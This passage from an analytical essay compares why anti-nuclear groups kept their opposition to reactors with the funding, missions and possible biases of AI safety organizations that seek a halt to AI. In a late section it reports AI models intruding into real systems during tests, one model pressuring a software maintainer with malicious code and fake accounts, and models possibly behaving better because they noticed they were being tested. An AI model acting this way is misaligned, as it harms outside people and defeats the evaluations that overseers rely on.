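Funding probably explains some of the persistence, especially among small single-cause groups and in larger groups' reluctance to announce a change. It does not explain the Sierra Club, the best-documented case.

### Why parties reversed and campaign groups did not

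Both of the organizations that reversed their position, the Finnish Greens and the Green Party of England and Wales, are political parties. A plausible reason is that a party needs support from a larger share of the public than a campaign group does. Suppose a quarter of British adults, about 13 million people, oppose nuclear power. A campaign group with 100,000 donors can support itself with donations from fewer than one in a hundred of them, without appealing to anyone else. A party usually needs at least 30 percent of the vote to win a seat in the British parliament, so it has to attract people who don't already agree with it. By 2022 a clear majority of Finns supported nuclear power, and the Finnish Greens were competing for their votes.

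An unpopular position also hurts parties in ways that it doesn't hurt campaign groups. The Finnish Greens left the government twice over new reactors, while a campaign group that loses the same argument can use the defeat to ask its supporters for donations.

Seeking votes cannot be the whole explanation, though. The British party's leader, Zack Polanski, had mocked investment in new reactors, and ordinary members proposed the change and voted it through, so it does not look like a leadership plan to win seats. The party's membership had roughly tripled since Polanski became leader in September 2025, and many of the newcomers had probably joined because of housing, inequality or Gaza. They had no past campaign against reactors to defend. Campaign groups with a high turnover of supporters also gain many newcomers, but they seldom give them a vote.

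The right to vote on policy is not enough to change a group's position either. Sierra Club members elect their board, and the club still opposes nuclear power. Some parties that need votes have also kept their position. The German Greens supported the nuclear phase-out to the end. The party grew out of the anti-nuclear protests, and many of its voters still expected it to close the reactors.

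## Identity as an explanation

Critics say that identity, as well as funding, kept anti-nuclear groups opposed to nuclear power. They have something like the German Greens' history in mind, but they use "identity" loosely. It can mean a group's founding purpose, the beliefs members must hold for other members to accept them, or a moral outlook in which a reactor stands for something else, such as rule by experts or unlimited growth.

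### The purpose a group began with

Greenpeace began with the 1971 voyage towards an American weapons test, and it kept treating bombs and reactors as one problem. In April 1995 about 250 of its activists occupied parts of the Sellafield reprocessing plant in north-west England. They timed the protest for international talks on nuclear weapons, as Millington recalls in *Memories of Greenpeace and its anti-nuclear campaign* (2026). Porritt, who followed the early voyages as a young man, says in *Nuclear Energy:Nuclear Weapons* that he had "zero in-depth knowledge" at the time, but the tests just seemed wrong. He adds that Greenpeace has been an anti-nuclear organization ever since.

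A group's founding cause does not permanently fix its positions. Greenpeace was confronting whaling ships by 1975 and seal hunters by 1976, according to the timeline in Pearce (1996), *Greenpeace Storm tossed*. The Green Party of England and Wales had opposition to nuclear weapons among its founding principles and still dropped its opposition to reactors. The Sierra Club, which began by protecting mountains, still opposes them. Founding purpose best explains the positions of the doctors' and peace groups, but because their original worry was weapons, their opposition to reactors needs the least explanation.

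### Belief as a condition of belonging

David Brower, who founded Friends of the Earth, liked to say that he had favoured reactors for 23 years before becoming a "born-again anti-nuclearist". He had once proposed building reactors instead of a dam at Echo Park, on the border of Colorado and Utah. Schrepfer traces his change of mind partly to an older distrust of weapons testing and partly to his opposition to economic growth, so the new belief suited convictions he already had. He was joking about being born again, but a second conversion would have been difficult because he had publicly admitted his error and built an organization around his new position.

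Stephen Tindale, the former head of Greenpeace in Britain, came out in support of nuclear power in 2009. He too described the change in religious terms, telling The Independent that it was "kind of like a religious conversion" because opposing nuclear power had long been "an essential part of being an environmentalist" (Hoskin, *Nuclear aspirations*). *Go Green, Go Nuclear?*, a European Conservative article unsympathetic to the older green groups, quotes a Greenpeace spokesman, Francisco del Pozo, who put it more bluntly: "You can't be a pacifist and pro-nuclear. And certainly not an environmentalist." His remark is about who counts as an environmentalist, so figures on deaths per terawatt-hour can't refute it.

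Supporters of nuclear power can get stuck in the same way. William Siri, who negotiated the Diablo Canyon deal for the Sierra Club, later said that the quarrel had made it "almost impossible psychologically for people to shift their position". He compared the two sides, including his own, to countries fighting a war that both know is stupid.

### Hard and soft energy

The best-known statement of the broadest kind of identity is Amory Lovins's 1976 essay in Foreign Affairs. On the "hard path", a country builds ever more large power stations, both coal and nuclear, and sends the electricity over long distances. On the "soft path", it wastes less energy and gets the rest from many small renewable sources, each matched to a particular use. Much of his argument was about engineering. A power station loses about two-thirds of its heat in making electricity, and a household may then use that electricity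 to make lukewarm water, which a solar panel on the roof could have heated directly.

But Lovins also thought that large, complicated systems needed powerful experts and central control. He wrote that nuclear power would be unattractive even if it were clean, safe and cheap, because of the kind of society it would bring. Others made the argument more fiercely, including the writer Jerry Mander, who argued in 1978 that accepting nuclear plants meant accepting a "technoscientific-industrial-military elite" to run them.

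*Nuclear Cognition* (De Kirby and Nordhaus 2022), a review written for the pro-nuclear Breakthrough Institute and covering fifty years of research, quotes Mander. It argues that people came to sort energy sources into two groups, one small, clean and natural and the other large, dirty and unnatural, and that they put nuclear power in the second group with coal, although it burns nothing. This sorting is a mental shortcut that can mislead people who have never thought much about energy, but for Lovins it was an openly stated political judgement that no study of reactor safety could refute.

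A dislike of concentrated power can be both part of a person's identity and a good reason to oppose nuclear power, so Premise 4's contrast between the two fails here. France and Sweden have run reactors for half a century and are still democracies, which counts against the prediction behind that dislike, that nuclear power would undermine democracy. Critics can also fairly object to any group that holds Lovins's objection but campaigns mainly on meltdowns, because its supporters will think the argument is about safety.

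### Whether fear is enough

The psychologist Paul Slovic offered an explanation that doesn't depend on group loyalty. In the late 1970s, he and his colleagues asked four groups of Americans to rank 30 activities and technologies by risk: 40 members of the League of Women Voters, 30 students, 25 members of a business club and 15 experts on risk. The League members and the students ranked nuclear power as the riskiest, while the experts ranked it twentieth.

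The League members and students expected nuclear power to cause fewer deaths in an ordinary year than anything else on the list, but they feared a disastrous year. Slovic later found that two qualities accounted for much of how people rate hazards. One is dread, which is high when a danger seems uncontrollable, involuntary and catastrophic. The other is unfamiliarity, which is high when a danger is new, invisible and slow to show its effects. Nuclear power scored high on both.

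Researchers have since found similar patterns in many countries. The Swedish psychologist Lennart Sjöberg objected that dread and unfamiliarity explain why the average person fears reactors more than bicycles, but are much worse at explaining why some people fear reactors more than others do. For campaign groups, the second question is the one that matters. For *Psychological Factors in the Nuclear Power Controversy* (1988), Levi and Holder surveyed 289 students at a college near a nuclear plant. Supporters and opponents knew about the same number of facts but differed in how far they trusted government and industry. Distrust can be part of an identity, but people can also learn it from experience. The Atomic Energy Commission, for example, had tried to hide its cooling tests.

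Dread also fades. *Talking about Nuclear Power Plant Safety*, by Bisconti Research, a firm that has long polled for the nuclear industry, reports that the share of Americans who rated the safety of nuclear plants highly rose from 35 percent in 1984 to 57 percent in 2021. The share was still 57 percent in the firm's survey for 2025. Greenpeace and the Sierra Club did not soften their opposition over those four decades, so something besides ordinary fear must have sustained it.

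### Culture and ideology

The anthropologist Mary Douglas and the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky argued in *Risk and Culture* (1982) that people pick out the dangers that threaten their way of life. They paid special attention to voluntary groups, which cannot pay their members or punish them for leaving, and so hold them together by pointing to a corrupt outside world and the hidden, irreversible dangers it creates. Radiation suits this purpose very well. Under this theory, a group has a motive for alarm even if it has no income to protect.

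Critics replied that the book scrutinized environmentalists' motives more than industry's, and that it explained why people worry without asking whether they are right to. The statistical support is also weak. When Sjöberg tested the theory with questionnaires, cultural outlook explained only about 5 to 10 percent of the differences in how risky people thought things were.

In *Elite Ideology and Risk Perception in Nuclear Energy Policy* (1987), the political scientists Stanley Rothman and Robert Lichter proposed that for some elites, worry about new technology was partly a stand-in for criticism of American society. In October 1980, one survey from their project went to 472 people who shaped nuclear policy, and 274 replied. Cohen and Lichter published the results in 1983 in *Nuclear Power: The Decision Makers Speak*, which appeared in a journal of the American Enterprise Institute, a think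 tank that favours free markets.

| Answer | Heads of activist groups (12 people) | Nuclear industry executives (127 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Develop nuclear power rapidly | 0% | 93% |
| The risks are unacceptable | 100% | 2% |
| Accidental release of radioactivity is a very serious problem | 83% | 1% |
| Sabotage is a very serious problem | 67% | 1% |
| Moral considerations are very important | 83% | 20% |
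| Engineering considerations are very important | 50% | 87% |

A majority of the activists rated 11 of 13 possible problems as very serious. Cohen and Lichter suspected that these answers were more a consequence of the activists' opposition than its cause, and concluded that empirical findings would not convince them. That may be true of some of the 12 activists, but it is odd to apply this reasoning only to them. A year and a half after Three Mile Island, almost no executive thought that a release of radioactivity was a very serious problem, and that answer seems just as likely to have followed from a position they already held.

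The survey does show that the activists' views were far from those of the experts, 95 percent of whom favoured nuclear development. Some of these experts worked for companies that served the industry, but a broader poll gave a similar result. Lichter and Rothman reported in The Christian Science Monitor's *Whose `expert' views on nuclear power?* that 1,000 leading scientists and engineers, chosen at random from Who's Who listings before the Chernobyl accident, called American plants safe by about six to one.

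The prediction that evidence would not change the activists' minds has a mixed record. The Natural Resources Defense Council, one of the groups whose leaders the researchers set out to survey, later backed subsidies for two nuclear plants in Illinois. Helm disputed Rothman and Lichter's theory almost at once, in an exchange with them titled *Is Opposition to Nuclear Energy an Ideological Critique?* (1988). Plutzer and colleagues tested the theory on random samples of scientists, journalists and federal policymakers in *Ideology and Elites Perceptions of the Safety of New Technologies* (1998). The theory implied that the scientists would be free of ideological bias, but all three groups showed it, so scientists' support for nuclear power was not purely technical either.

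### Experiments on expert opinion

Dan Kahan, a law professor at Yale, developed the modern idea of identity-protective reasoning. A person who reasons this way judges evidence by whether accepting it would set them apart from their own group. This can be sensible for an individual, because one citizen's opinion has almost no effect on whether a reactor gets built but can easily lose that citizen friends.

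Kahan sorts people by how much inequality of rank and power they accept and how far they think society should limit what individuals do. In an experiment published in 2011, he and his colleagues showed about 1,500 American adults a fictional scientist's photograph, impressive credentials, and a passage from his book. Some participants read that deep burial of nuclear waste was safe, while others read that it was dangerous. The participants then said whether they thought the scientist was a trustworthy expert.

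His credentials were the same in both versions, but readers were more likely to call him an expert when he agreed with the view common among people like themselves. Egalitarians doubted him more when he said burial was safe, and people comfortable with hierarchy and free markets doubted him more when he said it was dangerous. The gap was wider for a similar passage on climate change. The National Academy of Sciences had favoured deep burial in its published reports and had also concluded that people were warming the climate, so egalitarians were closer to its position on climate and the other group was closer on burial.

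A second study, published in 2012, tested 1,540 adults on science and arithmetic. People with higher scores saw less risk in nuclear power, whatever their outlook. But perceived risk fell more steeply with scores among the hierarchical individualists, so the two camps disagreed most among the highest scorers. If opposition to nuclear power came from ignorance, their disagreement should have shrunk as scores rose.

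Other researchers have repeatedly confirmed that political outlook is correlated with how people rate experts and risks, but they are less sure why. Ben Tappin, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand pointed out in 2020 that experiments like the one on nuclear waste can't easily separate loyalty from prior belief. Someone who has read a lot about leaking waste tanks has a good reason, apart from loyalty, to doubt a stranger who says that burial is safe. The further claim that able people use their skill to defend their side has less support. In 2023 Michael Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand found no link between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning in a large American sample.

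These studies also concern the general public, most of whom have only weak opinions about reactors. De Kirby and Nordhaus report that Americans who worry most about climate change are the least likely to support nuclear power. They also cite a survey in which more than half the respondents thought nuclear power was at least a moderate cause of climate change. What looks like tribal thinking may therefore be consistent reasoning from a false belief. Greenpeace's staff know that reactors emit no carbon dioxide, so they don't have that excuse.

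### How a policy can outlast its members' certainty

An anti-nuclear group can stay opposed to nuclear power even if its members are open-minded. Suppose it has 1,000 members, of whom 200 doubt its policy on reactors. Each year 10 percent of the convinced members and 30 percent of the doubters leave, and newcomers replace them. People who join mostly agree with the group already, so suppose 95 percent of the newcomers are convinced. After five years only about 50 doubters remain, though nobody has changed their mind.

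If persuasive evidence also gives doubts each year to 5 percent of the convinced members who stay, the doubters still never become a majority. Their share settles at about 15 percent, because they leave almost as fast as new doubters appear. The group as a whole therefore behaves as if it had ignored the evidence, even though every member in this example weighs it fairly.

This counts against premise 4 but not against the critics' conclusion. The critics would be wrong to call the members biased, but the organization would still be a poor judge.

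Past campaigns make a reversal even harder. Police arrested about 1,900 people during a blockade of the Diablo Canyon nuclear plant in September 1981. If the director of an anti-nuclear group decided the plant should stay open, they would have to tell some of the group's most loyal supporters that they had gone to jail for a mistake. That is harder than withdrawing a scientific paper, which usually embarrasses only a few co-authors.

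### People who changed their minds

If identity holds people in place, those who do change their minds should mostly be outside the groups when they say so. Four well-known converts fit this:

- **Stewart Brand**, who created the *Whole Earth Catalog*, a handbook of the American counterculture, predicted in 2005 that environmentalists would come round to nuclear power. He worked for himself.
- **Mark Lynas**, a British writer on climate change, argued for nuclear power from 2008. He later also apologized for having torn up genetically modified crops.
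- **George Monbiot**, a columnist at The Guardian, had been neutral. He came out in favour ten days after the Fukushima tsunami, on the ground that an old, badly designed plant had suffered an enormous shock and, as far as anyone knew, nobody had yet received a lethal dose of radiation.
- **Stephen Tindale** ran Greenpeace's British branch from 2000 to 2005. He wrote in *Why we should support nuclear power* (2014) that he had campaigned against it for 20 years and then decided he had been wrong.

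Tindale's case is the most informative of the four because he had been an insider. He told the industry association nucleareurope that he could not have changed his public position while he worked for Greenpeace, and that he felt obliged to speak up once he had left. His main objection to nuclear power had been the spread of nuclear weapons. He told The Independent that he had changed his mind gradually over about four years, and that reports of melting permafrost in Siberia had been the key moment. Avery recalls in the obituary *Stephen Tindale 1963-2017* that Tindale knew some former colleagues would attack him for breaking ranks.

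Three of the four gave climate change as their main reason for accepting nuclear power. Only Monbiot's main reason was the safety of reactors. That may be why the other three could change their minds. Someone who accepts reactors in order to stop global warming can still feel like an environmentalist, perhaps a more serious one than before. Someone who accepts them because of new evidence about radiation doesn't get that reassurance.

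Monbiot and Lynas do not seem to have become loyal to a pro-nuclear camp, either. In 2015 they and Chris Goodall, a Green Party member who had also changed his mind about nuclear power, urged the government to scrap the planned reactors at Hinkley Point because of their cost.

Four famous converts are not a fair sample, since campaigners who reconsider the evidence and keep their view rarely have articles written about them. People on the other side have also had to leave their jobs before speaking out. In February 1976 three engineers resigned from General Electric, which built reactors, and campaigned for California's Proposition 15. Employees who publicly contradict their employer usually have to leave, whatever the cause, so Tindale's silence at Greenpeace is weak evidence of anything specific to environmentalists.

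### Younger members

Newcomers with no past campaigns to defend might change a group's position without anyone having to recant. In 2023 Ia Aanstoot, a Swedish teenager who had joined the school strikes for the climate, launched a campaign called "Dear Greenpeace" with a pro-nuclear environmental group to get Greenpeace to drop its legal challenge to the European Union's decision to count nuclear power as a sustainable investment. She called Greenpeace's opposition outdated and unscientific. Greenpeace did not give way, and has called pro-nuclear environmental groups "tokenistic".

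The Young Greens, the youth and student wing of the Green Party of England and Wales, had more success. On 8 February 2025 they passed a motion to work with the party on reviewing its nuclear policy, and not to begin phasing out nuclear power until renewables could replace it. The Gryphon's *Young Green’s Seek to Review Green Party’s Anti-Nuclear Stance* reports that the vote was about two to one. Isaac Short, who proposed the motion, expected a more even split in the main party. The motion puzzled one student, who had assumed that Greens were "environmentalists who are anti-nuclear". The party dropped its blanket opposition to nuclear power twenty months later.

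Youth alone can't be the explanation, because in the American surveys that de Kirby and Nordhaus review, younger people are more likely than older ones to oppose nuclear power. The explanation is probably when someone joined the movement. An activist who joined in 1980 came in through marches against reactors and missiles, while one who joined in 2019 came in through climate strikes and has less opposition to nuclear power to unlearn. If so, a group that lets its members vote should change its policy some years after its recruits change, while a group run by long-serving staff may hardly change at all.

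### Telling identity from money and from judgement

If money were the main reason these groups oppose nuclear power, some staff would privately accept reactors but keep quiet in public, whereas if identity were the main reason, staff would believe what they say. Tindale's remark that he could not have changed his public position at Greenpeace seems to fit the funding explanation. But he described a gradual change of mind that began at about the time he stopped running the British branch, so he may well have believed the official position for most of his time there.

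Judging by the clearest cases, identity probably explains more of the persistence among the larger groups than funding does. Brower fought for his new view and lost his job over it. The Sierra Club's chapter delegates, who are unpaid volunteers, asked for a harder line on nuclear power in 2023. The club's board had earlier refused $30 million from the gas industry.

Separating identity from sincere judgement is much harder, because people who reason to protect their identity sincerely believe their conclusions. It is more useful to ask whether anything could have changed their minds, but on most subjects the record is ambiguous. Campaigners who still worry about waste, weapons or cost may be loyal to their group, right about the risks, or both. Bias is most strongly suspected in the narrow claims that the evidence has weakened most, namely that reactors are deadlier than fossil fuels and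 that every working reactor should close even if gas would replace it.

A researcher could learn more from an experiment. They could tell campaign staff the deaths, cost, waste and land use of several unnamed energy sources and ask which ones they would accept, then reveal the names and ask again. If many people accepted nuclear power from the figures and then rejected it by name, the name would have changed their answer. Some of them would have a good reason, since the word "nuclear" would also tell them about the link to weapons, so the unnamed descriptions would need to include that too. Nobody appears to have tried this on the staff of an anti-nuclear group or a reactor company.

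## How far AI safety organizations resemble anti-nuclear groups

Identity, and to a lesser extent money, seems to explain why some groups still want to close working reactors. Premise 5 is that the same explanation applies to the organizations that would defend an AI restriction. Most of them have called for a halt only since 2023, so they have no long record to judge, but their finances, aims and careers can be compared with those of the anti-nuclear groups.

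### What the critics conclude

Andrew Ng wrote about the "anti-AI coalition" in *How Anti-AI Propaganda Hurts the Public*, a letter in his newsletter, The Batch (27 March 2026). He describes a British group's study of which messages alarm people about AI. Warnings of human extinction had largely failed, warnings about warfare and environmental damage worked better, and warnings about job losses and harm to children moved people to act. Ng expects campaigners to switch to whichever messages work. He supports a White House proposal to override state laws that limit AI development.

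His charge does not fit ControlAI, a group that lobbies lawmakers in Britain, Canada and the United States for an international ban on superintelligence. In *Preventing extinction from ASI on a $50M yearly budget*, Miotti, Amadori and Alfour write that they campaign solely on the risk of extinction. They consider vague public dislike of AI insufficient and sometimes harmful, because it leads to half-measures.

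The charge fits the Future of Life Institute somewhat better. Its chair, Max Tegmark, told AFP that superintelligence could by definition "replace every human job", according to Energy Daily. That may well be true, and it attracts unions. But it also gives the coalition a reason to oppose superintelligence that evidence of safety can't remove, because an AI could do everybody's work and still be fully under control. Anti-nuclear groups gained a similar reason when they began to stress the cost of nuclear power.

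In *This time is always different* (2026), the economist Robin Hanson considers technologies besides nuclear power and argues that regions that blocked big changes have on average done badly. He says nobody has seen a committee with the power to hold back a change until it seemed good, and then allow it. In *AI pause regs look risky*, from September 2026, he calls the word "pause" misleading because researchers don't seem close to a breakthrough in controlling AI, so the rules could last for as long as regulators kept expressing concern. He also estimates that the cost of getting AI to answer a fixed set of hard questions has fallen about tenfold a year. At that rate, work that costs $1 million today would cost $1,000 in three years, and a regulator would have to watch ever more companies and computers to keep the same limit in place.

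Hanson's claim about committees is too strong. After biologists resumed gene splicing in the 1970s, a committee at the US National Institutes of Health relaxed the rules within a few years. Drug regulators make companies wait, but they approve dozens of new medicines a year. However, these bodies could learn from supervised experiments, which a complete halt to general AI might forbid. In any case, Hanson's argument is mainly about regulators, and it would hold even if every campaign group judged the evidence fairly.

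In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock (2026) of the Institute for Law & AI use the nuclear comparison to argue both for and against regulating AI. They write that "if you squint", calls to regulate speculative AI risks look like the old calls to regulate nuclear energy, and that the air pollution resulting from nuclear regulation has probably killed hundreds of thousands of people. But they also argue that nobody wants private citizens to buy nuclear weapons freely, so a technology with large military uses will need some rules. They conclude that governments should avoid heavy regulation for now and spend lavishly on testing, information and expert staff, so that they can act well later. They think a treaty against developing the most advanced AI is a bad idea, partly because rules are hard to change once a government has adopted them.

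### The same history as an argument for restriction

AI Impacts lists nuclear power among the technologies that existing institutions have held back for a long time. Another is geoengineering, the deliberate cooling of the climate, which scientists and activists have opposed so strongly that even research has suffered. The nuclear example counters the fear that halting AI would require a police state, since the United States stopped ordering reactors and remained a democracy. AI Impacts adds that governments can prevent an invention more easily than stop its spread, because other countries can copy a design once it exists.

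The stagnation of nuclear power shows that a country can hold back a technology without tyranny. It also did harm, because some of the reactors that were never built would have replaced coal. The precedent is less useful for judging whether a worldwide halt could work. China built dozens of reactors while America built almost none, but this did not matter to Americans who feared a meltdown near their homes. A halt to general AI, by contrast, would fail if one capable country carried on.

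Someone who cites nuclear power to show that a halt is possible should also accept it as some evidence that a halt is hard to end.

### Who pays

Greenpeace and Friends of the Earth depend heavily on small donations, while the larger groups that want to halt AI depend on a few very rich people.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit founded in 2000, expected to spend about $7.1 million in 2025, according to MIRI (2025). MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026) reports that about 350 donors gave $1.8 million that December. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, a grant programme, added $1.6 million. Early in 2026 an anonymous donor gave $2.9 million and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, gave $10 million. These gifts total $16.3 million, of which Moskovitz gave 61 percent and the 350 donors 11 percent. MIRI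 would therefore lose much less money by offending all 350 of those donors than by offending Moskovitz.

The Future of Life Institute depends even more on one person. In 2021, Vitalik Buterin, who created the cryptocurrency Ethereum, gave it a gift that Longterm Wiki's *Future of Life Institute (FLI)* values at $665.8 million. The institute's *Finances* says that the gift was unconditional, that part of it serves as an endowment, and that Buterin has no role in decisions. The institute spent $46.2 million in 2025, including $26.7 million in grants to other charities, while doing little fundraising. Its *2025 Audited Financial Statements* show assets of only $5.7 million, so a related organization presumably holds the endowment.

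An endowed group doesn't need new donors, so it has no incentive to frighten them. But it also loses a source of correction, because it can carry on for years after the public stops believing it, whereas a group that depends on small donations would shrink.

The PauseAI groups are much poorer. PauseAI US (2024) appealed for help when it had only enough money to last until the end of that year, after receiving nothing in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's main round. PauseAI UK has reported having about three months of funds left. In May 2026 the Future of Life Institute listed a $200,000 grant to PauseAI US (*PauseAI US*, 2026). A small group this short of money has good reason not to soften a message that a funder is paying it to spread.

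Some donors to AI safety organizations have also invested in AI. Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype, sits on the Future of Life Institute's board and is the main funder of the Survival and Flourishing Fund. In 2021 he led the first large investment in the AI company Anthropic, and Moskovitz took part. Unless they have since given up their shares, a halt to AI development could cost them a great deal. The gas companies that paid the Sierra Club stood to gain from the closure of coal plants and reactors, so suspicions about the companies' motives do not apply to these two donors.

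Moskovitz has also been the main funder of Open Philanthropy, a foundation now called Coefficient Giving. GovAI's *Conflict of Interest* says that most of GovAI's funding comes from Open Philanthropy. GovAI studies AI policy and does not campaign for a halt. The chair of its advisers works at Google DeepMind, and GovAI asks staff and affiliates to stay out of decisions where they have a significant conflict of interest. If its funding and contacts bias GovAI, they could as easily make it too friendly to AI companies as too hostile. Moskovitz evidently doesn't require the groups he funds to support a halt, so MIRI might keep his money if it stopped supporting one.

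| Organization | Money | Asks for a halt or ban |
|---|---|---|
| PauseAI (US and UK groups) | Grants and small gifts, with little in reserve | Yes |
| MIRI | $7.1 million spent in 2025, since then mostly from a few large donors | Yes |
| Future of Life Institute | $46.2 million spent in 2025, mostly from one past gift | Yes |
| ControlAI | Wants $50 million a year; major funders not publicly known | Yes |
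| GovAI | Mostly one foundation | No |
| Forethought's *2025 Fundraiser* (2025) | $4.1 million planned for 2026 | No |

The entry on ControlAI's funders is based on Longterm Wiki, a weak source. If ControlAI wants outsiders to trust its judgement about a ban, it should publish a list of its funders.

### Missions, careers and habits

PauseAI and ControlAI each have a single cause. PauseAI registered its Dutch foundation in 2024 with the goal "Mitigate the most catastrophic risks of AI", which is broader than pausing AI. It could accept general AI and still have work to do under its charter, though it would need a new name. The Future of Life Institute could change its focus more easily, since it has also worked on nuclear weapons and funds many other organizations.

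Many people in these groups could find other work. PauseAI UK's director, Joseph Miller, for example, is a researcher with more than four years' experience. If governments decided that developers could build general AI safely, the developers would probably hire more safety researchers, so some of the people best able to judge the evidence would gain from lifting a restriction. Organizers, lobbyists and the inspectors who enforced the restriction would not. A group's technical staff may therefore have different incentives from its campaigners. The same may have been true of the Union of Concerned Scientists.

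But people who can earn a living elsewhere can still be swayed by loyalty to a group, as the Sierra Club's volunteers were. Many AI safety researchers live or socialize with others in the field, so they could lose friends as well as a job if they publicly changed their minds.

ControlAI runs a different risk because it sets goals that it can count and tells staff to raise the numbers. Miotti and colleagues report more than 300 meetings with lawmakers, 120 lawmakers who support its campaign statement, and 21 public declarations in Britain by lawmakers it had briefed. They say that even a recent graduate can take one of these figures and "make it go up" with no danger of fooling themselves about progress.

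The method makes it hard for staff to exaggerate their success. But it measures only how many people agree with ControlAI, and the count would rise just the same whether superintelligence was becoming more or less dangerous. An office that spends ten years counting signatures seems likely to develop the kind of goal displacement that Merton described. A regularly published estimate of the danger, with reasons for any change, would give the staff another measure to track.

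Public commitments will also make it harder to change position. More than 30,000 people signed the Future of Life Institute's 2023 letter, and two of MIRI's leaders, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, published a book in 2025 called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. But their claim is about superintelligence built with anything like present methods, so they could support development based on a convincing new method without admitting that they had been wrong. Campaigners who had said that no reactor could ever be safe could not support a new design without admitting that.

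### Liking technology

Defenders of AI safety groups often say that the groups' leaders love new technology, unlike the opponents of nuclear power. Tegmark speaks of AI's "incredible opportunities to help humanity flourish like never before". MIRI's founders founded it to speed up AI development, according to Longterm Wiki. Connor Leahy, ControlAI's US director, helped start EleutherAI, which built large language models and gave them away.

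Early enthusiasm does less to distinguish AI safety organizations from anti-nuclear groups than it seems to, since David Brower also once favoured reactors. Hanson similarly says that most people who resist a big change have welcomed earlier ones and can explain why this one is different.

It matters more whether a group would want the technology if someone made it safe. Amory Lovins would have rejected even a safe reactor. Tegmark and the founders of MIRI seem to object to general AI because nobody knows how to control it, and research could in principle meet that objection. Some of their allies object for other reasons. A nurses' union may fear for its members' jobs, and a religious group may think machines should not take over human roles. As more such groups join, proof that AI can be controlled would satisfy a smaller share of the coalition.

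### A larger and perhaps irreversible harm

Nearly everybody survives a reactor accident and can learn from it, but AI safety groups fear an accident that would kill everyone. This difference changes how much evidence a reasonable person should demand, because a 1 in 200,000 chance of killing all 8 billion people has the same expected death toll as a certain accident that kills 40,000, the larger estimate for Chernobyl.

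Waiting could also lead to deaths that AI would have prevented. About 60 million people die each year. If general AI would prevent 1 percent of those deaths, mainly through better medicine, a ten-year halt would result in 6 million more deaths. The halt would still save more lives than it lost, on average, if it reduced the chance of extinction by more than about 1 in 1,300. This calculation counts only people alive today, and the 1 percent is a guess.

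Suppose good evidence lowers a campaigner's estimate of the risk of extinction from 10 percent to 0.1 percent. A 1 in 1,000 chance of extinction is still serious enough that the campaigner should support a halt if it would remove the remaining risk. Observers who saw only the campaigner's position, and not the estimates, couldn't distinguish this person from someone who had ignored the evidence. The size of the harm therefore gives AI safety groups a better excuse for persisting than anti-nuclear groups had, and also makes them more likely to persist.

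Winter and Bullock object that the possible benefits may be just as large, because advanced AI might prevent a nuclear war or a pandemic. If so, delaying AI also carries some risk of catastrophe, and a small probability of catastrophe from AI is not enough by itself to justify the delay. They add that authoritarian states would probably continue the research if democracies stopped.

### Richer opponents

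A restriction on general AI would face wealthy opponents. Leading the Future, a political fund backed by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, started in 2025 with more than $100 million, over twice the Future of Life Institute's total spending that year. Miotti and colleagues estimate that ControlAI would have about a 10 percent chance of winning an international ban with $50 million a year, and about a 30 percent chance with $500 million a year.

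But reactor manufacturers and utilities were also much richer than the people who sued them, and they still lost in several countries. Lobbying can be cheap. ControlAI says that a single employee in Canada, with no previous policy experience, briefed 89 lawmakers in about six months. *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach* compares the group's work with eight British campaigns, including one each by Greenpeace and Friends of the Earth, and judges it among the most cost-effective ways to reduce the risk of extinction from AI. A group's success at recruiting lawmakers is not evidence about whether it will know when to stop.

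Opponents of nuclear power also had rich allies, because coal and gas companies gained when reactors failed. No industry of that size obviously gains from a halt to AI. Ng argues that large AI companies exaggerate the dangers to hold back rivals whose products are free. That motive might lead them to support strict licensing, but a complete stop would hurt them too.

Wealthy opponents make it less likely that a mistaken group could keep a restriction in place by itself, but they don't improve the group's judgement. The opponents could also weaken during a long halt, as the nuclear industry did when its welders and suppliers left, though AI companies could at least keep selling the systems they already had.

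### Evidence that has not yet turned

AI has had no equivalent of the successful tests of emergency cooling. In the summer of 2026 Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. Its staff had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected the models to the internet. Anthropic concluded that the models had discounted signs that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt to hide what they had done. Meta and Google confirmed that their models had also entered real companies' systems during tests.

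The UK AI Security Institute reported in October 2026 that, during a test, another Claude model had submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the person who ran it. No harm resulted. When the institute replayed the scenario, newer Claude models attacked less often, but they also said more often that they were being tested, so they may have behaved better because they had noticed the test. Reactor equipment such as a cooling pump can't notice a test and behave differently, which is one reason good test results reassure people less about AI than about reactors.

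These incidents are evidence that capable systems can do harmful things their makers did not intend, though they do not show that AI will kill everybody. Human error helped cause some of them, and the damage was small. Still, a reasonable person would not have become much less worried after reading about them.

Defenders of AI safety groups may therefore say that the comparison fails, because anti-nuclear groups ignored good news and AI safety groups have had little good news to ignore. This does not refute the critics, who predict what the groups would do if the evidence turned towards safety. A fair-minded group and a biased one would both have kept asking for a halt in late 2026, so someone who thought there was a 50 percent chance that a group was biased should still think so after seeing it ask for one.

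The nuclear case shows how hard it is to predict this early what positions AI safety organizations will end up taking. Nobody listening to the Union of Concerned Scientists and the Sierra Club at the core-cooling hearings could have known which of them would later support keeping safe old reactors open.

A restriction on AI might also delay evidence about whether the fears are justified. Hundreds of reactors kept running after construction slowed, and their record supplied much of the evidence about nuclear safety. If AI development halted, the systems that people fear most would not exist, so a decade without disasters would reveal little about them. Hanson makes this objection to a pause. *AI pause: the case for ASAP*, an essay in favour of pausing soon, mentions a related worry that if governments pause and AI then doesn't seem dangerous, the public may turn against AI safety work in general.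 Groups that fear such a backlash would have a motive to keep stressing the danger.

### Positions that have changed

There has been no direct test, so the best evidence is how these groups have handled smaller surprises. MIRI has changed course more than any anti-nuclear group did. In 2005, when Yudkowsky became worried about superintelligence, it switched from speeding up AI to studying AI's dangers. In 2024 it switched from technical research to campaigning for a halt, after admitting that its main research effort had "largely failed". An organization that cared mostly about continuing its usual work would have kept doing the research.

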